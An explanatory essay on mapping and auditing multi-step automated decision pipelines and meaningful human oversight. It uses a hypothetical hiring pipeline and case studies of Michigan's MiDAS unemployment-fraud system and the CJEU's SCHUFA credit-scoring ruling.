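# Documenting and Auditing Multi-Step AI Pipelines and the Place of Human Oversight

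## What a multi-step AI pipeline is and what a map of it shows

A multi-step AI pipeline is a series of steps, at least one of them automated, in which the output of each step is the input of the next. Employers use them to sort job applications, lenders to assess credit, and public agencies to check benefit claims. Different organisations often run different parts of a pipeline, and people look at cases only at some steps. A written record of the pipeline should let someone who had no part in building it find out what happens to a case, who is responsible for each part, and whether anyone considers the case before the outcome reaches the person it affects.

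### One application, five steps

Suppose 500 people apply for a job. Each CV upload is an initiation, the event that starts a case through the pipeline. Software parses the CV by extracting employers, dates and qualifications into the fields of a form. A model uses these fields to give the application a score from 0 to 100, a fixed rule ranks the applications by score, a recruiter opens the top 40 and picks ten for interview, and an automatic mailer replies to every applicant. Each of these operations is a step, whether a model, a fixed rule or a person performs it. A hand-off occurs when one step passes its output to the next. The employer rents the parser and the scoring model from two suppliers, so some hand-offs cross from one company to another.

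The mailer is the point of effect, the step at which something changes for a person. It sends 10 applicants an invitation and 490 a refusal. The recruiter has looked at 30 of those 490. The other 460 refusals are unreviewed effects, meaning effects on a person that happen before any human has judged that person's case. The recruiter's step is a human checkpoint, a step at which a person can approve, change or stop an output before it goes further, but only for 40 applicants. The employer can truthfully tell the public that a recruiter reviews every shortlist, even though nobody has reviewed 92% of the applicants. Even for the 40, the step may be only a nominal checkpoint, one that exists on paper but where the person lacks the time, information or authority to judge. This is the case if the recruiter has ten minutes for all 40 and sees scores without CVs.

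A pipeline map is a record of every step, hand-off, human checkpoint and point of effect from initiation to human impact, with an owner for each, that is, a named person or organisation that answers for it. A simple map of the invented employer's pipeline could look like this:

| Step | Performed by | Owner | Output handed on | Human checkpoint | Change for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
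| Parse | Software | Supplier A | Form fields | None | None |
| Score | Model | Supplier B | Number from 0 to 100 | None | None |
| Rank | Fixed rule | Head of recruitment | The 40 highest-scoring applications | None | None yet, but 460 applications go no further |
| Shortlist | Recruiter | Recruiter | Ten names | Yes, for 40 applications | None |
| Answer | Automatic mailer | Head of recruitment | Emails to all 500 | None | Invitation or refusal (point of effect) |

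The ranking rule decides the outcome for 460 people two steps before the refusal reaches them, so an employer who wants a person to consider them has to place that review before the mailer runs. The table is still incomplete because each hand-off also needs an owner, someone responsible for noticing if, for example, supplier B's model receives garbled fields from supplier A's parser.

Real pipelines are less tidy. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the hiring pipeline of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who translates it into keywords and filters and searches a commercial platform called TalentClue. The analyst then makes a shortlist from the profiles the platform returns, and the employer decides. Galdón-Clavell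 identified what the agency could not see at each stage. Nobody recorded the keywords, the analysts' reasons for leaving a candidate out, or which candidates the search had failed to return, and the vendor did not disclose its matching and ranking logic. Better documentation of the software would not have closed the first two gaps, because they were in work that people did by hand.

### The pipeline and the supply chain

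A pipeline, the route that one case takes through a system's parts, is easily confused with the supply chain those parts came from. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines the organisational supply chain as a network of organisations linked by relationships relevant to developing or deploying AI, such as investment, ownership, and the provision of chips, data or models. Its dataset covers about 9,700 actors. The company that designed the chips for supplier B's model belongs in that network, although it never handles an applicant's file. The recruiter handles 40 files but does not appear in the network, because it contains organisations and the recruiter is an individual.

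The two overlap where a supplier's component runs on live cases, and there it becomes difficult to say who is responsible for an outcome. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, argue from a review of literature and regulation that a parser may be unbiased on its own and still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. For example, the parser might leave "years of experience" blank whenever a CV contains a career break. If the scoring model then treats the blank as zero, people who took parental leave drop below fortieth place, yet each supplier can show that its own product met its specification. Sharma and Molamohammadi also argue that no single party could see enough to audit the integrated system, even if all of them cooperated. That is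 a strong claim for a study without measurements, but it is consistent with the Barcelona case, where the agency was responsible for a search whose logic it could not inspect.

### When a person can judge

A recruiter who reads an application before the refusal goes out can still change the outcome, while a review after the decision takes effect can only repair the consequences. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs complaints about online platforms' decisions, provides for the later kind of review. Verfassungsblog (2025) pointed out that the initial decision on a user's post may be automated, with qualified staff involved only afterwards. A manager who looks at quarterly figures judges the pattern across many cases rather than any individual case.

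*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the drawbacks of a similar scheme. Approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and degrades into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Monitoring for exceptions depends on vigilance, which fades over time. Reviewing aggregate performance scales well, but harm to individuals is discovered late.

It may also go unnoticed. In Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time posts, Galdón-Clavell found that 9.00% of women reached a shortlist, compared with 11.87% of men. The ratio, 0.758, is below the 0.80 that US guidelines use as a benchmark for adverse impact. A manager who saw only the totals would have had no reason to look for this gap. The data did not include candidates' qualifications, so the audit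 could not determine how much of the gap came from the candidates, the platform or the analysts.

Human review before a decision takes effect can be weakened by automation bias, which *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) describes as people's tendency to over-trust a machine's output and disengage from critical review. A recruiter who sees a score of 34 before opening the CV may reject a candidate they would have chosen from the CV alone. Known remedies include asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the software's recommendation, and requiring a written reason whether they agree or disagree with it. A map that marks a checkpoint should therefore state what the reviewer sees and in what order.

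*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* is draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) that the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, updated in March 2026. It counts human involvement as meaningful only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision to the person, and if the reviewer has the authority and training to change the result. Spot checks do not qualify because they miss some cases, and neither does designing the system. Under the taxonomy in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), someone who must click "approve" on every output and does so by routine supplies no oversight, while someone outside the normal flow with a real capacity to monitor and intervene may supply a good deal. The two positions are compatible, but I think neither covers the other's concern, because the guidance is about whether a person judged a particular applicant and the taxonomy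 is about whether anyone has the running system under control.

 A map has to serve both purposes.

### Why descriptions of components leave out the connections

Documentation for AI grew up around the parts. A datasheet, a format that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed for datasets, records what a dataset contains, how its makers collected, cleaned and labelled it, and which uses it suits. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, does the same for a model: its type and version, its training, its intended uses and its test results. System cards and similar formats describe a whole product, with its objectives, inputs and outputs and often a diagram of how the components interact. (AI companies also use the name "system card" for the safety report that accompanies a new model.)

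In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats. They classified 18 as dealing with data, including two that also dealt with models, and only eight as dealing with systems. Practice lags behind these proposals. They also cite research that found evaluation results in fewer than 30% of public model cards.

Even complete cards would leave a gap, because a component's behaviour can change once it joins a larger system. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) had language models rank sets of four job candidates, presented in all 24 possible orders, and the same qualifications received different rankings depending on the order. In a pipeline, the software that delivers the files sets that order. Because the order is part of the hand-off between components, neither supplier has an obvious place to record it. A system card comes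 closer to filling the gap, but it usually covers one organisation's product and leaves out the employer's ranking rule, the recruiter and the refusal email.

### The arithmetic of small errors

If each of the five hiring steps is right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and no step corrects another, the chance that all five are right is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. Of 50,000 applications, about 4,800 would then meet at least one error, although each step errs on only about 1,000. Adding steps with the same accuracy lowers the chance further. Morris and colleagues, who develop workflow software, calculate that ten steps at 90% each all succeed only 35% of the time, and that each step needs to be about 99% reliable for all ten to succeed 90% of the time. They add that real workflows rarely meet these assumptions.

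Fewer applications are affected when the steps' errors are correlated. If every step stays at 98% but all five fail on the same applications, say CVs with an unusual layout, only 1,000 cases meet an error and 49,000 pass cleanly. If no two errors fall on the same application, 5,000 cases meet one each. Independent errors therefore affect nearly as many people as possible. But when errors are correlated, the steps agree with one another, so a second model gives little warning that the first was wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

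Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' preferences were random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none.

The 98% may itself be lower in a pipeline, because a supplier tests a component on clean inputs and the pipeline feeds it another component's output. *Planner-as-Router* (2026), a study of workflows that divide a task among several models, reports end-to-end accuracy of 27.8%, compared with the 43.1% predicted from the steps' separate accuracies. The figures come from a small pilot with an acknowledged confound, so they are better evidence that the shortfall can occur than of how large it usually is.

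A later step can also reduce the number of errors by catching them. If the recruiter corrected half of the 4,800 faulty cases before the mailer ran, 2,400 would remain. Whether a later step can do this depends on what it receives. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, planted a wrong intermediate result in the first stage of a four-stage pipeline and ran it on 120 mathematics problems with four small open models. On their main model, the pipeline kept 37% of its fault-free accuracy when each later stage received only its predecessor's message, and 76% when the second stage also received the original problem. An inspector without access to the problem changed no answers on two of the four models. Stronger models may recover more, and a human recruiter may perform differently, but it seems sound to conclude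 that a reviewer needs the CV, not just the score, to find a parsing error.

### Checking the map against the pipeline

A map can be wrong from the start or go out of date when a supplier changes its software. An auditor checks the map against what the pipeline does. The main evidence is the trace, an automatic step-by-step record of one case or run. If an applicant was refused, the trace could show whether the recruiter opened the file before the rejection email was sent, and for how long. The audit may find that the map includes a checkpoint nobody staffs or omits a filter the pipeline uses.

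Organisations can be sincerely mistaken about how much their tools decide. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on evidence that over 30 employers volunteered between March 2025 and January 2026, concludes that many employers using automated recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026), summarising the findings, says most of these employers had thought their tools only supported a human decision. The ICO did not conduct an audit, and an audit would have needed records of individual cases to show whether any one employer relied on solely automated decisions. Where no such record exists, as with the analysts' keywords in Barcelona, the auditor can report the gap but cannot reconstruct what happened.

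## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: a chain that ran from flag to wage garnishment

The keyword searches in Barcelona left no record for an auditor to check, but Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency kept a log of which person or process moved each fraud case from one stage to the next. A series of lawsuits has put parts of that log before judges. The agency's software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went live on 1 October 2013. Until August 2015, it could take a case from a mismatch in wage data to a finding of fraud, a penalty of four times the disputed benefits and the interception of a tax refund, without any official judging the case.

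MiDAS was a simple system that ran on logic trees, sets of if-then rules that the agency had supplied. In a 2020 ruling in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, a suit by five former claimants, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

### From a wage mismatch to a garnished wage

Some cases began when MiDAS compared the wages an employer had reported for a person in a quarter with the benefits that person had drawn that quarter. Others began when a former employer objected to a claim and a staff member opened an investigation. The agency asked employers to list earnings for each of the quarter's 13 weeks. If an employer did not, MiDAS spread the total evenly across the quarter, a practice known as income spreading. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti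 Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a later appeal in the same suit, Judge Alice Batchelder gave the example of a woman who draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. The formula credits her with $100 in every week of the quarter, so her January benefits look improper.

MiDAS next sent the claimant a questionnaire, the only step that staff could not perform themselves. It asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers to the second question. MiDAS made a finding of intentional fraud against anyone who chose "I needed the money" or one of two answers saying that someone else had filed or reported for them, even if they had answered "no" to the first question. According to Batchelder, four other answers led to a demand for repayment without a fraud finding, and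 only "Other" stopped the case from being decided automatically. The form did not contain the word "fraud". Claimants who corresponded online had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency.

Many of the people MiDAS contacted had little chance of replying. The system searched back six years, so it sent messages to people who had long since stopped claiming benefits, either at old postal addresses or through a generic email with instructions to check an online account. When mail came back as undeliverable, the agency left the address in the system and MiDAS kept using it.

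The steps, as Lawson's rulings describe them, were these:

| Step | Performed by | Change for the claimant | Who could act there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | MiDAS, or staff after an employer's objection | None | The employer, by supplying weekly wages |
| Questionnaire | MiDAS | None, but the 10 or 14 days begin | The claimant, if the form arrived |
| Finding | MiDAS, usually at night, or staff using the same logic trees | Fraud finding; any current benefits end (point of effect) | Staff, within the logic trees |
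| Notices | MiDAS | Repayment and penalty assessed (point of effect) | The claimant, by appealing within 30 days to an administrative law judge |
| Demand letter | MiDAS | Debt due, with interest at 1% a month (point of effect) | The claimant, by paying or by appealing late for good cause |
| Interception of tax refunds | MiDAS, through the federal and state tax authorities | Refund lost (point of effect) | The claimant, by paying first; the head of the collection unit could not stop it |
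| Wage garnishment | Collection staff | Part of wages lost (point of effect) | Staff, who could agree a payment plan |

The penalty was double the overpayment for a first finding below $500 and four times the overpayment for $500 or more. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, owed $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. The notices came as three documents. Two had the same title and form number but different contents, and neither mentioned the other. None said that claimants could appeal late for good cause.

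When MiDAS had both opened and decided a case, every effect down to the lost tax refund went unreviewed unless the claimant appealed. People worked on these cases afterwards, but few could reopen the question of fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Lawson's 2021 ruling on which claims should go to trial, describes a collection unit that made and took phone calls about payment. When callers asked about the fraud finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy forbade transfers between its toll-free numbers. According to Batchelder, Michigan's Auditor General found that more than 90% of calls to the number printed on the notices went unanswered. A bankruptcy unit assembled files so that the state could oppose the cancellation of claimants' debts, but had no procedure for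 checking whether the finding behind a debt was correct.

An administrative law judge could look at a case afresh, but according to Batchelder, claimants arrived at hearings without knowing what they had to answer because the agency's records were not available there. They also had to wait, as FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported a backlog of appeals that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

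### What the word "batch" recorded

MiDAS displayed each case's history on a staging screen, which was a fairly good trace for an administrative system of 2013. A case went from "created" and "opened" through "pending fact finding" and "pending adjudication" to "determination issued" and "issue closed". The screen listed each change of stage with either a staff member's username or the word "batch", which meant that MiDAS had made the change automatically. An agency employee explained these entries in testimony that Lawson relied on in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, issued a day after the ruling that reconstructs the pipeline.

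The file could establish that a person had been involved only if that person had edited it, so an examiner who read a case and changed nothing would not have appeared in it. A username proved that someone had changed a stage, but not that the person had exercised any judgment. Both problems came up when the agency's witnesses tried to say who had decided the plaintiffs' cases.

Hyon Pak's files are the clearest example. An employee entered Pak's old handwritten answers into MiDAS and opened the cases, and about four hours later "batch" moved them from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed". One agency employee testified that she saw no evidence of automatic adjudication. Another swore that she had decided the cases herself, and added that Pak had not responded to the agency's questions. But he had answered three of the five questionnaires and ignored the last two, apparently because he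 thought they were duplicates.

In Michelle Davison's file, by contrast, staff names appear beside every entry but one, and an examiner swore that he had made the decision and that his manager had approved it. Yet the agency had mailed the questionnaire to an address that Davison had probably left, and nobody sent it again when she called to change her address to a homeless shelter. Staff were involved at nearly every stage, but she still did not get a chance to answer. She won a late appeal in May 2017.

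### Kristen Mendyk's case

Mendyk drew benefits from July 2011 to March 2012. After an employer objected, the agency investigated her in 2012 and again in 2013. On 4 November 2013 it sent a questionnaire to a house in Saint Charles, Michigan, where her former husband lived and which she says she left in 2011. She did not reply. Her file contains three fraud adjudications, dated 1 November, 8 November and 14 January. A staff account called "wisemans 1" opened the cases. "Batch" then moved them from "pending adjudication" to a decision and to closure within several seconds, at times between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness still gave her opinion that an examiner had made the findings. Lawson found it curious that the witness had not addressed the word "batch".

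The dates are odd too. The first adjudication came three days before the November questionnaire, and the second came four days after it, well within the 14 days allowed for a paper reply. MiDAS may have been treating her failure to answer the 2012 questionnaire as the default. Whatever the explanation, anyone who had compared the log with a written description of the process would have had reason to ask about the timing.

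On 25 February 2014 the agency put her debt at $32,748, made up of $9,355 in benefits, $22,702 in penalties and $691 in interest. Between May 2014 and July 2016 it collected $5,983.71 from her tax refund and wages. In October 2016, after the US Department of Labor had reviewed the automatic findings, an employee mailed her a new determination, which also came back as undeliverable.

Mendyk says she learned of the findings only when she tried to claim benefits again in 2017. That is hard to accept in full, since she filed for bankruptcy in December 2016 and listed her debts to the agency in that case, and her online account shows regular visits from January 2014. She also conceded that she had misreported her wages, but maintained that it was a mistake. In April 2017 she signed a consent judgment admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70. But fraud under Michigan's statute requires an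 intentional misrepresentation, and MiDAS had no means of assessing intent. The log shows no stage at which a person assessed Mendyk's intent before the agency took her money.

### Reading the 85% and the 44%

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed all its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Of the 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, MiDAS had decided 40,195, and reviewers reversed 85% of them. MiDAS had started the other 22,589 before referring them to an investigator, and reviewers reversed 44% of those. Both percentages are in effect late override rates, the share of automated outputs that human reviewers change or reject, though in the second group the reviewers were overriding colleagues as well as software. The agency began refunding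 more than $20.8 million.

The figures do not show that human review caused the difference of 41 percentage points. Cases were not assigned to the two groups at random, and those that went to an investigator may have differed from the start. One likely difference is whether the person had returned the agency's questionnaire. The Department of Labor found that most of the intentional-misrepresentation cases it examined were automatic findings against people who had not returned it, and the agency's reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to respond. If such cases were concentrated in the computer-decided group, that group's reversal rate would have been higher even if the investigators had been no more careful than the software.

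By May 2017, reviewers had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 fraud findings with some staff involvement that they had reviewed, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, or about a third of all the staff-handled cases reviewed by then, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice the Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5% it already had information that had arrived after the decision, and in 5% there had been no overpayment.

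The largest single cause of error in the cases people handled was a rule that the software also applied. Staff who made fraud determinations used the same logic trees as MiDAS. If a questionnaire was not returned, an examiner had to find fraud, just as "batch" would. In his ruling of 21 December 2020, Lawson wrote that the trees had compelled the results for the named plaintiffs whether an employee or MiDAS applied them. An examiner who has no authority to reach a different answer is only a nominal checkpoint, however much time the agency allows for each file.

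The percentages come from the agency's review of its own work, conducted under new leadership and after a lawsuit, so it could have had reasons to defend old findings or to clear them away. A flag could also have had some basis even when the fraud finding was reversed. The agency reported that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The 85% therefore measures wrongful findings of fraud. The share of people who owed nothing was smaller, and the agency's figures do not include it.

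A higher and more widely cited figure, 93%, comes from the first part of the same review, which covered only cases the computer had decided. Michigan Public's *State review* reported it under a headline about the state's fraud findings in general, and Legal Reader gives the counts, 20,965 reversals in 22,427 cases. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an earlier appeal, attributes the review to the Auditor General, but the agency's own reports describe it as agency work. Batchelder noted in 2023 that the figure had since come into question.

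The 93% and 85% reversal rates can both be right. If the later group of 40,195 cases includes all 22,427 cases, the agency reversed about 13,200 of the remaining 17,800, or 74%, which makes the combined rate 85%. This reconciliation is only approximate because the agency evidently changed how it counted. In May 2017 it cited more than 20,000 automatically decided cases and roughly 28,000 with staff involvement. By August the first group had nearly doubled and the second had shrunk by more than 5,000.

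The boundary between the groups also varied in court. The agency estimated there that about 14.8% of its determinations potentially came from what an earlier group of plaintiffs called auto-adjudication, whereas by its August 2017 count the computer had resolved 64% of the unappealed cases. The lower figure may cover only cases that no employee touched, and the higher one all cases in which the software made the decision. Mendyk's cases, which an employee opened and "batch" closed, would count as automated only under the second definition. Anyone who publishes a rate of automated decisions therefore needs to specify which step they are counting.

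### Three organisations and one set of rules

The agency owned the rules and supplied the logic trees, and its project manager testified that it alone controlled them. FAST Enterprises, a software company, signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt its commercial product. It configured "almost all aspects of" MiDAS, trained staff and developed the templates for questionnaires and notices, which it had agreed would meet the legal requirements for delivery. Witnesses disagreed about who wrote the wording of those forms. One said that no contractor had helped, while others placed FAST employees on the team that wrote it. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, helped to write the tender, advised on fraud policy and ran the project office.

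CSG gave conflicting advice. It recommended that MiDAS produce only recommended decisions for an examiner to review, which would have put a human checkpoint before any decision took effect. That checkpoint would have been lopsided, since examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject a recommendation but not to accept one. CSG also proposed a questionnaire that stated the possible penalty and had a title making clear that it was a fraud inquiry. The agency adopted neither the examiner review nor the clearer form, but it did adopt CSG's proposal to prorate earnings when employers and claimants gave no usable figures. CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the finding too punitive. The tender that CSG helped to prepare called for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff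 intervention".

Responsibility was just as divided inside the agency. One team handled findings and another collections. Sharon Moffett-Massey became director in April 2014, when MiDAS was already running, and her name appeared on the questionnaires and notices under the words "authorized by". Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy group, reviewed forms before they went to the director, but testified that he had not personally checked whether certain forms were legally sufficient. He had not reviewed the legality of income spreading either.

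When claimants sued, each contractor argued that the agency alone was to blame. In 2020 Lawson held that the plaintiffs' injuries were fairly traceable to both firms, a low threshold that plaintiffs must meet for a court to hear their case. He called CSG the closer case because advice alone might not have been enough, but CSG had also managed the project and monitored the system's performance. In 2021 he found enough evidence of causation for a jury to consider the claims against both. FAST said it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson replied that Michigan law had already required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims, and that a program could not be a representative. The contracts had left these arguments for a court to settle afterwards, whereas the EU's AI Act, for example, sets separate duties for developers and users in advance.

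### Where the courts located the harm

Claimants sued state officials in *Zynda v. Arwood* in April 2015, before the agency switched off automatic findings, and the case settled in February 2017. The agency agreed to review the old findings. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), it also agreed to send fraud determinations by post as well as email, use wage records that tied earnings to particular weeks, and delay collection while an appeal was pending.

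*Cahoo*, which followed in March 2017, sought damages from individual officials and the contractors. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, allowed the due process claim to proceed and dismissed claims about equal protection and unlawful seizure. It held that the right to a hearing before losing property was already clearly established. The judges were still assessing allegations at that stage, including the allegation that no human took part in the findings. Staff names were later found in the files, and the plaintiffs dropped their claim that the agency hardly ever used human review, arguing instead that the review was cursory. In December 2020 Lawson refused to let them represent all 67,740 people whose cases had passed through MiDAS, partly because human input varied from case to case and only some people had received notice of the accusation.

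By 2023 four plaintiffs remained in the appeal, and the Sixth Circuit ruled two to one that Moffett-Massey and Geskey had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The judges disagreed about which step in the pipeline deprived the plaintiffs of property. The majority placed the loss at collection, months or years after the fraud finding, when the agency denied new benefits, intercepted refunds or garnished wages. None of the four had lost benefits they were still drawing, and each had received notices and a right to appeal before collection. The majority found no earlier case that clearly condemned this arrangement. Batchelder, in dissent, placed the loss at the finding itself, because that was when the agency declared people guilty and imposed the penalty, and argued that a later appeal could not replace a hearing beforehand.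 Even the majority wrote that it made no sense to let a computer program make fraud findings that depend on intent. The claims against the two contractors were still pending at the time.

A map of the chain should mark both the point where a debt is created and the point where money is first seized. A debt can harm someone before any money moves. Cahoo discovered the full amount of hers on a credit report while she was preparing for bankruptcy. The date of the first seizure mattered in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action in the state courts. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people whose first loss of money came on or after 9 March 2015, which would have excluded Mendyk, whose first seizure came in May 2014. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that the agency had initially estimated that 40,000 or more people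 were affected, that 8,205 qualified under the limit and that 3,206 of those filed claims. The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the plaintiffs were to get back more than 100% of what the agency had wrongly claimed from them.

The legislature passed a bill that bars the agency from basing a fraud finding solely on a discrepancy that a computer has identified (Michigan Legislature, *Unemp. Benefit Reduction; Penalties*, 2016). For benefit years from May 2017, the agency must also have the employer's weekly wage information before it can establish fraud from unreported earnings. A package of laws passed a year after the bill cut the standard penalty to the amount obtained for a first offence and one and a half times that amount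 for later ones (Michigan Legislature, 2017). The agency can still recover overpayments from benefits, wages and tax refunds under the version of the *Michigan Employment Security Act* in effect since July 2026 (Michigan Legislature).

### What a map drawn in 2013 would have caught

A pipeline map drawn before the launch would have shown that no human checkpoint came before the fraud finding. It would also have shown that the finding required a judgement about intent, yet the only earlier step that collected evidence of intent was a multiple-choice form whose first answer the software ignored. Naming an owner for each hand-off would have revealed that nobody at the agency was responsible for checking whether the form had reached the claimant. Listing each person's powers would have revealed that the head of the collection unit could not stop a collection. All of this was in the design documents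 or known to staff by October 2013.

The map might well have misrepresented the examiners' role. It would have listed cases sent to staff as reviewed, which would have reassured readers, unless whoever drew it had asked what examiners could decide that the logic trees did not already dictate. Income spreading would probably have appeared as a harmless calculation, "quarterly wages divided by 13". Someone had to run it on a person who had worked for only part of a quarter to see the damage. The map also could not have shown how much mail would be returned or how many calls would go unanswered. The agency could learn that only by counting once the system was running.

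A map would also have left out the penalties and interest paid into the agency's contingent fund, which grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public. Some of what the map did contain would not have surprised anyone in charge, since the agency had asked in its tender for findings without staff intervention. Geskey testified that he had recommended more than once against the decision trees for fraud, and that the recommendation "went unheeded".

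## SCHUFA credit scores: when a score passed between companies is already the decision

Michigan's agency owned the fraud rules, sent the notices and collected the money, but in consumer credit different companies play those roles. SCHUFA is a private company that rates consumers' creditworthiness. When a German bank turns down a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score, the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it, and SCHUFA can reply that it refused no one. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing the score can itself be the decision.

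### Two companies and one refusal

SCHUFA's score is a probability that a person will behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. The company places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will act as others in the group have. It passes the score to a bank, which grants or refuses the loan.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the Administrative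 Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Article 22 gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU treats the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

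SCHUFA argued, according to the National Law Review, that any harm came from the independent decision of whoever used the score. The CJEU disagreed after considering the article's three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. For the significant effect, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

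The judges therefore found that SCHUFA's step was automated and that the bank's step produced the effect on the applicant. The result is the same even if a bank employee signs every refusal, as long as the score plays the determining role. On a pipeline map, the bank's refusal is still the point of effect, because nothing changes for the applicant before then. The map also has to show that the law may treat the previous step, taken by another company, as the decision.

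### The gap between the companies

The CJEU was concerned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA had that information but would not have been required to give it to OQ, because its score would not have been a decision. The bank might have been required to provide the information, but it generally could not have done so. SCHUFA's scoring would also not have had to meet one of the three exceptions or provide their safeguards, although it was automated and largely determined whether people got credit.

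Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that Article 22 duties fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. The judgment did not outlaw credit scoring, but left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception, which that court seriously doubted. The German provision regulates the *use* of a score but not its production, so, like SCHUFA's argument, it leaves a gap where the score passes from agency to lender.

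### Measuring how far a score settles the outcome

The CJEU took the phrase "almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court's findings and did not itself measure how closely banks follow SCHUFA scores. Anyone mapping a pipeline needs a more exact record, for each hand-off, of how far one step's output determines the next step's result.

At a hypothetical bank, loan officers see an agency's credit score with every application, and the bank's cut-off is 600. In one year, 1,000 applicants score below 600, and the officers refuse 970 of them. A rule that refused everyone below the cut-off would have refused the same 970, so the officers changed the outcome for at most 30 people. On this measure, the human step adds little.

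The 97% does not prove that the officers defer to the score. They also see payslips, existing debts and bank statements, and people with low scores often have problems that any careful lender would notice. An officer could reach 970 refusals by judging every file on its merits or by never looking past the score. In the second case no person has judged the applicants, so the officer is a checkpoint in name only and the refusals are in substance unreviewed.

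The bank can tell these cases apart by having officers decide some applications without seeing the score. Suppose it picks 400 of the 1,000 files at random and gives officers 200 with the score and 200 without. Officers refuse 194 of the files with the score. If they also refuse 192 of the files without it, they would have reached almost the same result on their own. If they refuse only 120, seeing the score raises the refusal rate from 60% to 97%, a difference of about 370 of the 1,000 applicants. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in rates is roughly 30 to 44 percentage points, so 200 files per group are enough to detect an effect this large. Without random selection, the comparison would have the same weakness as Michigan's reversal rates.

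The comparison shows which step decides the outcome, but the bank would need repayment data to find out whether the decisions are good. A large difference would not mean that the score was wrong, because the agency may know about unpaid debts that do not appear in the bank's file, and many of the 370 extra refusals could be sound.

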